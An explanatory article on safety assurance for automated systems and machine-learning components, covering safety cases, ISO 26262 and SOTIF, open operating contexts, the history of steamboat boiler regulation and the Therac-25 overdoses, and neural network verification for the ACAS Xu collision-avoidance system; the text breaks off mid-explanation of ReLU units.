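# Safety assurance for automation in open contexts and for machine learning in safety-critical functions

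## What safety assurance is, and what open contexts and learned components change

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that gives people justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable. That confidence has to rest on argument and evidence that outsiders can inspect. Engineers practise safety assurance on aircraft, railways, cars, nuclear plants, medical devices and industrial robots, where a failure can injure or kill. It has worked well in the older fields. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

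The methods behind that record were developed for machines whose task, surroundings and parts engineers could describe in advance. Two developments now make these methods harder to apply. Some systems act without a human in places that nobody can describe completely, such as city streets. Engineers also now fit some functions to data by machine learning instead of writing them. A robotaxi combines the two developments, but they are separate problems, and a system can have either one without the other.

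### Hazard, risk and the safety case

With an automatic garage door, a harm would be an injury to a child the door hits. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as the door closing while someone stands beneath it. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare death and a frequent bruise can both deserve attention.

The manufacturer adds two safeguards. A light beam across the opening reverses the motor when something interrupts it, and a force limiter stops the motor when the door meets resistance. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone stands under the door in one closing out of 100,000, that the beam misses that person one time in 1,000, and that the limiter fails one time in 1,000. If the two safeguards fail independently, the door crushes someone once in 10⁵ × 10³ × 10³ = 10¹¹ closings. The risk that remains after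 all safety measures is called the residual risk. It is never zero, and here it depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If they always fail together, because the same power surge disables both, the door crushes someone once in 10⁸ closings, which is 1,000 times as often.

Calculation cannot determine whether that residual risk is tolerable. The National Academies treat tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, and observe that the same aircraft has different risk limits in commercial and military service.

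*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The top claim for the door might be that it is acceptably safe in a private garage. Smaller claims support it: the list of hazards is complete, every hazard has a safeguard, and the safeguards work. These rest on test reports and an analysis of faults that could disable both safeguards. A reviewer can challenge any step in this argument. The argument holds only for the stated application and environment, so it would no longer apply if the same door were installed at a nursery school.

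### The V-model and its assumptions

Engineers traditionally develop such systems using the V-model, a sequence of steps named for the shape of its diagram. The left arm of the V starts with hazard analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Each hazard yields a safety requirement, for example that the door must stop within 300 milliseconds of the beam being interrupted. Designers then divide the requirement among the components: 50 milliseconds for the sensor, 50 for the controller and 200 for the motor. At the bottom of the V, programmers write the code. On the right arm, testers verify each component against its own requirement, then the assembled parts, then the whole door against the original safety requirement. The aim is to find mistakes early, when they are cheap to correct.

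Car makers follow this sequence under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) describe its chain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Hazard analysis produces safety goals, each goal carries an integrity level (a grade of required rigour), and every requirement below the goal inherits that level. For software, the standard lists 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. An assessor can follow the chain from a hazard down to a line of code or from the line back up to the hazard, which is called traceability. Without it, an assessor could see from test reports that many things work, but not whether those things keep people from harm.

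The sequence rests on three assumptions:

- Engineers can specify the task.
- They can describe the environment in which the system will perform it.
- They can check each part against a requirement.

These assumptions are easy to miss because they held for most of engineering history. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner, find the assumption of complete specification built into the left arm of the V model. Similarly, the National Academies say a safety case succeeds only if the system operates in an environment similar to the one its designers considered. The garage door meets all three assumptions tolerably well, but a self-driving car in a city does not.

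### Open contexts and the operational design domain

Simon Burton and Richard Hawkins, in a 2020 study for the University of York, use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex or it changes. Their example is Volvo's test cars in Australia. Volvo had developed its large-animal detection system in Sweden, where the large animals are mostly elk. The system used the ground as its reference for judging distance, so a hopping kangaroo appeared farther away than it was while in the air, and nearer again when it landed.

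No part of the car had failed. A requirement to detect large animals would have looked complete in Gothenburg, and the cars would have passed every test Volvo thought to set. Volvo could add kangaroos to the list, but it could not learn from the list what else was missing.

Automation alone does not create this difficulty. McDermid and colleagues point to the Docklands Light Railway in London, an automated line with a good safety record. Physical barriers control access to its tracks, and a signalling system controls its trains. The engineers described the environment and then built it to match. The National Academies call such fully mapped and modelled surroundings a closed world, but nobody can close off a city in this way.

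Developers of automated vehicles can, however, limit where and when the vehicles drive. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, for example on mapped streets, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 50 km/h. SAE International, an engineering society, includes the ODD in its widely used scale of driving automation. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, drives without human intervention inside a predefined domain, and a Level 5 vehicle would do so everywhere. An ODD reduces what a safety case must cover. If a vehicle never drives in snow, for example, its safety case doesn't have to show that it can do so safely.

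But an ODD still leaves the context open, because it names conditions and cannot list everything that may happen under them. A kangaroo, a loose mattress or a child in a costume can appear on a mapped, dry street at noon. Even the listed conditions form too many combinations to test. Thirty features of a scene, each either present or absent, give more than a billion combinations. The contents of the domain also change after the ODD is written. For example, cities that had no rental scooters one year had thousands soon afterwards, while the streets and weather stayed the same.

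A road can become wet within a minute, which takes a vehicle designed only for dry roads outside its intended domain. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay inside that domain. They therefore want the safety case to cover operation outside it wherever handing control back to a human would be impracticable or unethical. A driverless car must then be able to detect that it has crossed the boundary and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside, in the conditions that its designers meant to exclude.

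### Faults, and functions that were never good enough

Volvo's problem with kangaroos also falls outside the scope of ISO 26262. That standard covers functional safety, the freedom from unacceptable risk caused by faults in hardware or software, and it defines a hazard as a source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". The definition includes a snapped camera cable, but not a camera that works exactly as specified and is dazzled by low sun. It also leaves out a driver who comes to trust assisted steering so much that he stops watching the road, an example Salay and colleagues used in 2017 to argue for a broader definition of hazard.

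A second standard, ISO 21448, addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a function that is inadequate although nothing in it is broken. It covers the limits of sensors and learned components, as well as foreseeable misuse. Its central term is the triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes an inadequacy of the system and can lead to a hazard. Low sun is a known triggering condition for cameras, and engineers can respond by adding a radar or excluding certain hours from the ODD. The leaping kangaroo was an unknown triggering condition until the Australian tests revealed it.

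Most of the work ISO 21448 requires is finding triggering conditions. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a process in which developers search repeatedly for these conditions, address each one through the design or tighter operating limits, and finally argue that the remaining unknown ones are acceptably unlikely.

Burton and McDermid complain that the standard gives no guidance on setting an acceptable probability. They add that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. Single causes such as glare are easy to think of, but it is much harder to predict combinations, in which a certain light, road surface and internal state of the vehicle together have an effect that none of them has alone. Burton and McDermid conclude that robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, is not enough, and that engineers must also build in resilience,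 the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. This seems right as a design goal, but it is awkward as an assurance goal because someone must produce evidence that a system will cope with events that nobody can list.

### How engineers train a network, and what happens to traceability

Nothing so far depends on machine learning. A learned component raises a separate difficulty, which begins with how engineers make it. They fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it from a specification.

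In supervised learning, the most common method for perception, engineers collect examples and attach the right answer to each. For a pedestrian detector the example xᵢ is a picture and the label yᵢ might be "pedestrian". The neural network is a mathematical function f(x; θ), where θ stands for its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The weights usually start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. A loss function ℓ turns the size of each mistake into a number, and the average over all n examples is

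L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

For every weight, the training algorithm computes whether a small increase would raise or lower this average. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where ∇L collects those computed slopes and η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats the step a great many times, usually on small batches of examples. Engineers then freeze the weights and measure the error rate on pictures that they had kept out of the training.

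No one ever writes down a definition of a pedestrian. The garage door's controller, by contrast, contains a line of code that reverses the motor if something interrupts the beam, and an assessor can find the line, read it and name the requirement it fulfils. No line or weight in the network corresponds to a requirement in this way. The same weights help detect pedestrians, prams and lamp posts, so an assessor learns nothing about any requirement by inspecting one of them. Retraining the network may also produce very different weights. Salay and colleagues note that two trained networks can differ greatly in structure even when they behave alike, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

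Several of the usual checks on code also lose their meaning. One ISO 26262 technique forbids the multiple use of variable names, which a trained network doesn't have. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Almost any image exercises almost the whole network, so a perfect score is easy to get and testers learn little from it. In a research plan on certifying AI for US airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged low-level traceability and repeatable testing inappropriate or infeasible for many AI technologies.

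*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) rejects the idea that a training set can serve as the specification. A training set covers only the cases in it, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set. For example, "if something interrupts the beam" applies to every cat or ladder that will ever pass under the door. Successful training also does not count as verification, because the algorithm has fitted the network to those same examples. The National Academies add that even a network with zero loss on its training data may err on new images, and that the available statistical guarantees rest on assumptions that are violated in practice. The best known of these assumptions is that new data resemble the training data. Engineers call a violation of this assumption distribution shift.

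Some traceability remains with a learned component. "Identify pedestrians" is still a requirement, and an assessor can trace it up to the hazard of hitting one. Engineers can specify what the training data must contain and check the data against that. Salay and colleagues also suggest partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple rule can discard any detection that is. Traceability is lost only between the requirement on the component and the weights that are supposed to meet it, and good data are the main means of restoring it. But according to the National Academies, a picture has so many pixels that every picture lies far from every other, so it is unclear what it would mean for the data to cover the possible inputs. Many projects also use data that someone collected for another purpose.

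The size of the remaining gap is hard to state fairly. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and consider the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. But the first figure counts wrong answers per picture, while targets for critical subsystems usually count dangerous failures per hour, and a car receives many pictures of the same pedestrian before it reaches her. The errors in successive pictures are not independent, however. A network that misses a person in an unusual coat in one frame will probably miss her in the next, so the error probabilities cannot be multiplied as they were in the garage door example.

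### The semantic gap and three kinds of uncertainty

Engineers turned to machine learning for perception largely because they could not write the specifications. Salay and colleagues, again following Spanfelner, suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", since people always define such categories at least partly by example. Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd similarly observe in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that, to a system that receives an image as pixel values, a pedestrian is an emergent phenomenon that the pixels themselves do not define.

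This problem is called the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. It can arise even in systems without learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of the requirement "maintain a safe distance", which is precise only once the context and assumptions are stated. Suppose the distance must let a car stop before a stationary obstacle. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the car needs vt + v²/(2a). At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, that is about 19 metres. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², it is about 103 metres. The two distances differ by a factor of more than five, and neither takes account of a lorry behind the car or a child with a ball on the pavement.

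Burton and McDermid give three causes of the gap. The environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with other machines and people are too, and decisions pass from a human to a machine that lacks the human's understanding of the situation. The gap mattered less in older vehicles because the driver supplied the judgement that the specification left out. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a person told to drive from York to London, who fills in the thousand details that the instruction omits. Without a driver, engineers have to write that judgement down or find data from which a network can learn it, and the system will lack whatever they overlook.

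From the gap and its causes follow doubts of different kinds, which Burton and McDermid separate:

- Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the definition of safe behaviour, including the description of the ODD and the level of risk that people will accept, is right and complete.
- Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, for instance in fog or on an input unlike any before.
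- Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the safety argument and its evidence are complete and valid.

Suppose a test report states that a network detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians. Here, specification uncertainty concerns whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian, and technical uncertainty concerns whether the network will detect her in the rain at dusk. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the test pictures resembled the streets where the car will drive, and whether they still will next year. Doubts about specification and performance add to assurance uncertainty, because a safety argument can be no more certain than the definitions and measurements it relies on.

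The distinction can also help a regulator decide where to look first. Burton and McDermid imagine a regulator who finds more accidents than the target allows. If the excess belongs to one manufacturer, the regulator might work with that company to reduce its assurance uncertainty. If the excess is similar across all makes, specification uncertainty is the more likely cause, and the rules themselves need revision. The inference is rough, because different makes that use the same sensor may also fail in the same way.

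In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd relate this to the distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. They argue that safety assurance tries to turn uncertainty into risk wherever certainty is out of reach. This was possible for the garage door because somebody could measure how often a beam fails. Nobody at Volvo could have estimated the probability of the kangaroo problem before the tests in Australia.

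### Closed or open, programmed or learned

The context in which a system works and the way engineers produce its functions can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Programmed function | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed context** | An automated train on a protected, signalled line | A camera network that sorts known parts inside a locked robot cell |
| **Open context** | Emergency braking by hand-written rules on public roads | Pedestrian recognition on city streets |

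All three assumptions of the V-model hold for the train. In the robot cell, engineers cannot trace the network's weights to requirements, but they can fix the lighting, list the parts and lock the gate, so they can test the network on something close to everything it will encounter. An assessor can trace every line of hand-written emergency braking code, but the rules still omit whatever the engineers did not foresee. For example, a rule that ignores stationary radar echoes, so that the car does not brake for every overhead sign, may also ignore a stopped lorry. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that uncertainty about the open world complicates the definition of safe behaviour however engineers implement the system. Pedestrian recognition on city streets combines both problems, because engineers can neither list every situation nor trace the weights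 to requirements, and each problem makes evidence about the other harder to gather.

Both axes are matters of degree, and two systems in the same cell can differ widely. Burton and McDermid expect a function that reads traffic signs and warns of the speed limit to be easier to assure than pedestrian recognition for automated driving in cities, even though both may use a trained network on public roads. Authorities publish catalogues of their signs and design them for easy recognition, and a human driver still controls the car's speed when the function misreads one.

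## Steam boilers and the Therac-25: how earlier technologies changed assurance

Engineers had to change their safety methods for new technologies long before neural networks. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), system safety computer scientist Nancy Leveson drew lessons for software from one such change. High-pressure steam engines and software both came into wide use before people understood how they failed.

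### Boilers that nobody understood

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). He opposed higher pressures because they made explosions more likely. William Shields writes in the encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton petitioned Parliament to outlaw high-pressure engines. But their patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. These were more powerful and economical, and steamboat owners adopted them. Boilers then began to explode, and passengers died from scalding, flying iron or drowning.

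According to Leveson's essay, engineers quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder but knew little about the boiler, where the explosions happened. They still added a valve to release steam when the pressure became dangerous and a lead plug that was supposed to melt when the boiler became too hot, but the number of explosions kept rising. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but the operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices. When a boiler burst, people usually blamed the operator or the owner and rarely the designer.

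In 1824 members of the US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that they had virtually no information about boilers and that the proposal died. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry.

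Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, list what the team found:

- Water in a boiler does not split into hydrogen and oxygen, so exploding hydrogen could not be the cause.
- Water injected into a boiler full of hot steam lowers the pressure. Many people had believed that it flashed into steam and burst the boiler.
- A boiler can explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

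The last finding shows why a safety valve was not enough. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fire going to save time, so the water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. The boiler could then burst at a pressure too low to open the valve.

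### Two steamboat acts

Congress passed its first steamboat safety act in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The act required boiler inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, his only income from the work. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing by looking at a boiler.

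The act of 1852 created a federal inspection service and required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which an inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. The act capped working pressure at 110 psi, so a boiler at the limit had to withstand 165 psi. It also required an adequate water supply, iron plate stamped according to its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it, and it let inspectors license engineers.

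Langlois and colleagues give yearly estimates of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. Grouped into the periods before, between and after the two acts, their estimates work out as follows:

| | 1831–38 | 1839–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions per year | 7.9 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Deaths per year | 92 | 111 | 72 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 21 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 246 | 92 | 28 |

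The risk per mile of steamboat travel was already falling before the second act, because traffic grew much faster than explosions did. But the public saw the yearly counts, which rose until 1852. Leveson's essay also relies on counts, including a Commissioner of Patents' estimate of 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths between 1816 and 1848.

To separate the effects of the acts from this trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the yearly figures. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, explosions per person-mile were about 65 per cent lower than the model would otherwise predict. This effect disappeared when they moved the second act's date to 1848 or 1850, which supports linking the drop to the real date. The paper is a first draft with only 36 years of data, so the 65 per cent figure is rough. Still, the difference between the two acts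 makes sense, because only the second required a test that could find a weak boiler.

The 1852 act did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and these kept exploding. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, where the authorities had enforced high standards since the later nineteenth century. These counts are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference. American insurers and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) eventually introduced uniform boiler codes. Some of their rules address a single type of failure. For example, the ASME code bans boilers with lap seams, an old type of joint, from high-pressure service once they are more than 20 years old. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, explains that cracks in these seams take many years to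 develop.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam had to produce X-rays by hitting a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The main hazard was the strong beam reaching a patient with no target or filter in the way.

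The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that one person wrote the software over several years and reused parts from earlier machines.

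The software ran several tasks at once, and these tasks shared data without proper coordination. This allowed a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which tasks happen to run. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from the company's own description:

1. The operator types "x" for X-ray by mistake and moves the cursor to the bottom line of the screen. The keyboard task marks data entry as complete.
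2. The treatment task reads the mode, chooses the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. Within those 8 seconds the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons and returns to the bottom line.
4. A waiting routine runs several times while the magnets are being set. It checks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it turns that flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore misses any later edit.
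5. Another task reads the corrected mode and turns the turntable to the electron position.
6. The treatment task finds data entry still marked as complete and moves on. No check compares the beam settings with the position of the turntable.

The machine was then ready to fire the strong beam with only the electron equipment in place. This happened on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The dose monitor showed an underdose because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam again. The patient died five months later.

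A second patient at the same centre received an overdose on 11 April and died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction and found that it depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly. Leveson and Turner count six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

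The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class began. A physicist there traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the screen. Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on that machine, because the hardware circuits kept the beam off. The shared error makes comparing the two machines something like a controlled experiment. When AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, it added hardware safeguards against software errors.

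### A fault tree without software errors

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 in the form of a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as an overdose, back to the failures that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of two rare failures if either is enough to cause the event, and multiplies them if the failures are independent and both must happen together.

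The tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "Computer selects wrong mode". The report justified neither number, and neither apparently covered software errors. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware* (1995), quotes the assumptions behind the analysis. Testing was assumed to have reduced programming errors, and the tree left out any that remained. The analysis also assumed that software does not wear out and that computers make mistakes only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The tree therefore left out software errors, which caused the Tyler deaths.

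After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The company changed the switch arrangement and told users that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". *Medical Devices* suggests that AECL may simply have multiplied in the typical failure probability of such a switch, 10⁻⁵. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed an unexplained burn that December, the hospital's staff did not suspect an overdose, and their physicist later wrote that this was because of the claimed improvement. In February 1986 AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury. Less than four weeks later, the first Tyler patient received his overdose.

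### Why failure rates do not carry over to software

If engineers run 1,000 switches for 1,000 hours each and ten fail, they can estimate a failure rate of 10 in 1,000,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and apply it to the next switch made. They can do this because the switches wear out by the same physical process at slightly different times.

AECL was right that software does not wear out. Its faults are design faults, which every copy contains from the first day. If 1,000 copies of the Therac-25's program received the same keystrokes at the same speed, they would all produce the same result. A fault causes harm only if someone uses the machine in a way that triggers it. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and during that time the operator had become a faster typist. The chance of an overdose could therefore rise without any change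 to the program.

Redundancy also works differently in software. If three hardware units each fail independently one time in 1,000 and a circuit accepts the majority answer, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two units fail together. The probability of this is about 3 × (10⁻³)² = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Three copies of one program do not protect against a design fault, because all three make the same mistake. Aircraft makers therefore had separate teams write different versions of a program, a method called N-version programming. But if the teams find the same cases difficult, their versions may fail together. If all three versions failed on exactly the same cases, the probability would still be 10⁻³, more than 300 times the calculated value. Leveson's essay cites several experiments, some of them her own, and a mathematical analysis that cast doubt on whether separately written versions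 fail independently.

### Integrity levels and required processes

Standards bodies responded by regulating how engineers develop software. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies give traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. For random hardware failures in continuous use, the levels are numerical limits, ranging from fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁵ hours at SIL 1 to fewer than one in 10⁸ hours at SIL 4. For software, the standard instead recommends techniques, and at higher levels it recommends more of them and does so more strongly.

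DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, takes a similar approach. Its C edition grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. One Level A objective requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. If a garage door must reverse when something interrupts the beam or the motor meets resistance, this takes three tests: one with only the beam interrupted, one with only resistance and one with neither.

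Neither IEC 61508 nor DO-178C, in the editions that the National Academies cited in 2025, offers a way to approve a trained network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. DO-178C dates from 2011 and has no objectives specific to machine learning. It also requires developers to trace code to requirements, which does not work for network weights. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI in functional safety but sets no requirements.

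Even for ordinary software, compliance with a process is only indirect evidence of safety. An assessor can confirm that reviews and tests took place, but has to infer that few dangerous errors remain. In her essay, Leveson complains that authorities mandated techniques without evidence that they work. She asks, for example, whether formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check programs, lead to fewer errors. The essay is more than thirty years old, and commercial aviation has an excellent safety record under DO-178, but that record is for whole aircraft, with trained pilots and backup systems, so it cannot show how much the software process contributed.

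Leveson also objects that integrity levels treat safety as a kind of reliability. The Therac machines show that the two differ. The Therac-25's software worked correctly tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, while the Therac-20 in Chicago kept tripping its breakers but hurt nobody. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements rather than the code. Checking code against requirements will miss these errors, a gap that SOTIF later addressed for cars.

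One argument for process standards is that direct evidence of safety is often unobtainable. To observe one failure at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would need about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Leveson's essay recommends that standards set general criteria for acceptable methods and require competent engineers. It also recommends simple designs. A computerised shutdown system at a Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, and its engineers could apply formal checks to it. The system planned for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and combined control with shutdown, which made it too complex for such checks. A simpler design reduces the need to infer safety from the development process but does not remove it.

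### The assumption inside each method

Each of these methods assumes a particular kind of failure. The hydrostatic test assumes that a boiler bursts because its metal is too weak for the pressure. AECL's fault tree assumed that parts break at random, and DO-178 assumes that people make mistakes when they turn requirements into code. If a new technology fails in another way, engineers can apply the old method correctly and get no warning. Someone who checked only the arithmetic in AECL's calculation would have found nothing wrong. A new technology can therefore require a new kind of evidence, and more of the old kind may only add to misplaced confidence.

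Boilers fit this account in part. The safety valve guarded against excess pressure but not against metal that had weakened at normal pressure. Once investigators had corrected the false theories, Congress could require a more suitable test. But much of the progress came from practical experience. Crews already knew that explosions were associated with low water, though they could not explain why. In the years just before 1852, many boats acquired the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was at the dock. By contrast, the Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. Langlois and colleagues date wider understanding to 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the Institute's. Under the 1852 act, the Treasury also introduced the controversial Evans safety guard, which Bernhardt (2008),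 in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats as a failure of scientific technology.

The analogy between boilers and software is weakest where physics made boilers easier to assure. All boilers obey the same physical laws, so the results of an experiment in a Philadelphia quarry applied to boats on the Mississippi. A boiler also has a margin of strength, so if it holds at 165 psi, an inspector has good reason to expect it to hold at 110. Software has no comparable margin. The Therac-25 could handle an edit that took ten seconds and give a fatal dose after one that took seven, and studying that error would reveal little about the errors in another program. Retraining a neural network adds a further problem because it can change the network's behaviour everywhere at once. By contrast, the basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, so the inspectors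 of 1852 were testing a machine already in use for more than a decade.

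## ACAS Xu: neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to succeed the collision warning equipment on today's airliners. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes a few numbers about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system looks up its advisories in a large table, and researchers have proposed replacing that table with neural networks. The networks would be learned components in a nearly closed context, because the designers know every input and the table supplies the right answer.

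### A table too large for the aircraft

Engineers computed the table in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and calculated a score for every advisory in every state. Seven variables describe a state: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

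Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing points where neighbouring scores varied smoothly. That still left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Modern computers can hold this much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version below about 120 MB that would run on older equipment. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6 per cent of states.

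A neural network that approximates the stored scores can replace them. Julian and colleagues' first network took up 2.4 MB and disagreed with the table in about 2 per cent of states, but it was 50 times slower. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, so only one has to run for a given state. In the version that later studies analysed, each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Each has 13,305 adjustable numbers, and the roughly 600,000 across all 45 networks fit into less than 3 MB.

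Networks trained with the usual squared-error loss estimated the scores well but often ranked the advisories wrongly, because the best two scores tend to be close together. Julian and colleagues put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking. The share of turn advisories that the network preserved rose from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks, so on average the compression made the system no less safe. But simulations test only some of the possible encounters. Unlike the table, which holds a finite number of answers, a network also accepts every value between the table's points, and it is impossible to test all of those values.

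### Stating a property and searching for a violation

Formal verification is a way to prove that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied it to the 45 networks. Each of their properties consists of bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, the bounds are:

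- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 960 for the intruder

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which in these networks marks the best advisory. A program called a solver then searches for a counterexample, an input inside the bounds for which "clear of conflict" does score lowest. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs inside the bounds.

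The hidden units make this search difficult. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, z). Engineers call this function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is not linear, but it consists of two linear cases:

- The unit is on: z ≥ 0 and the output equals z.
- The unit is off: z ≤ 0 and the output equals 0.

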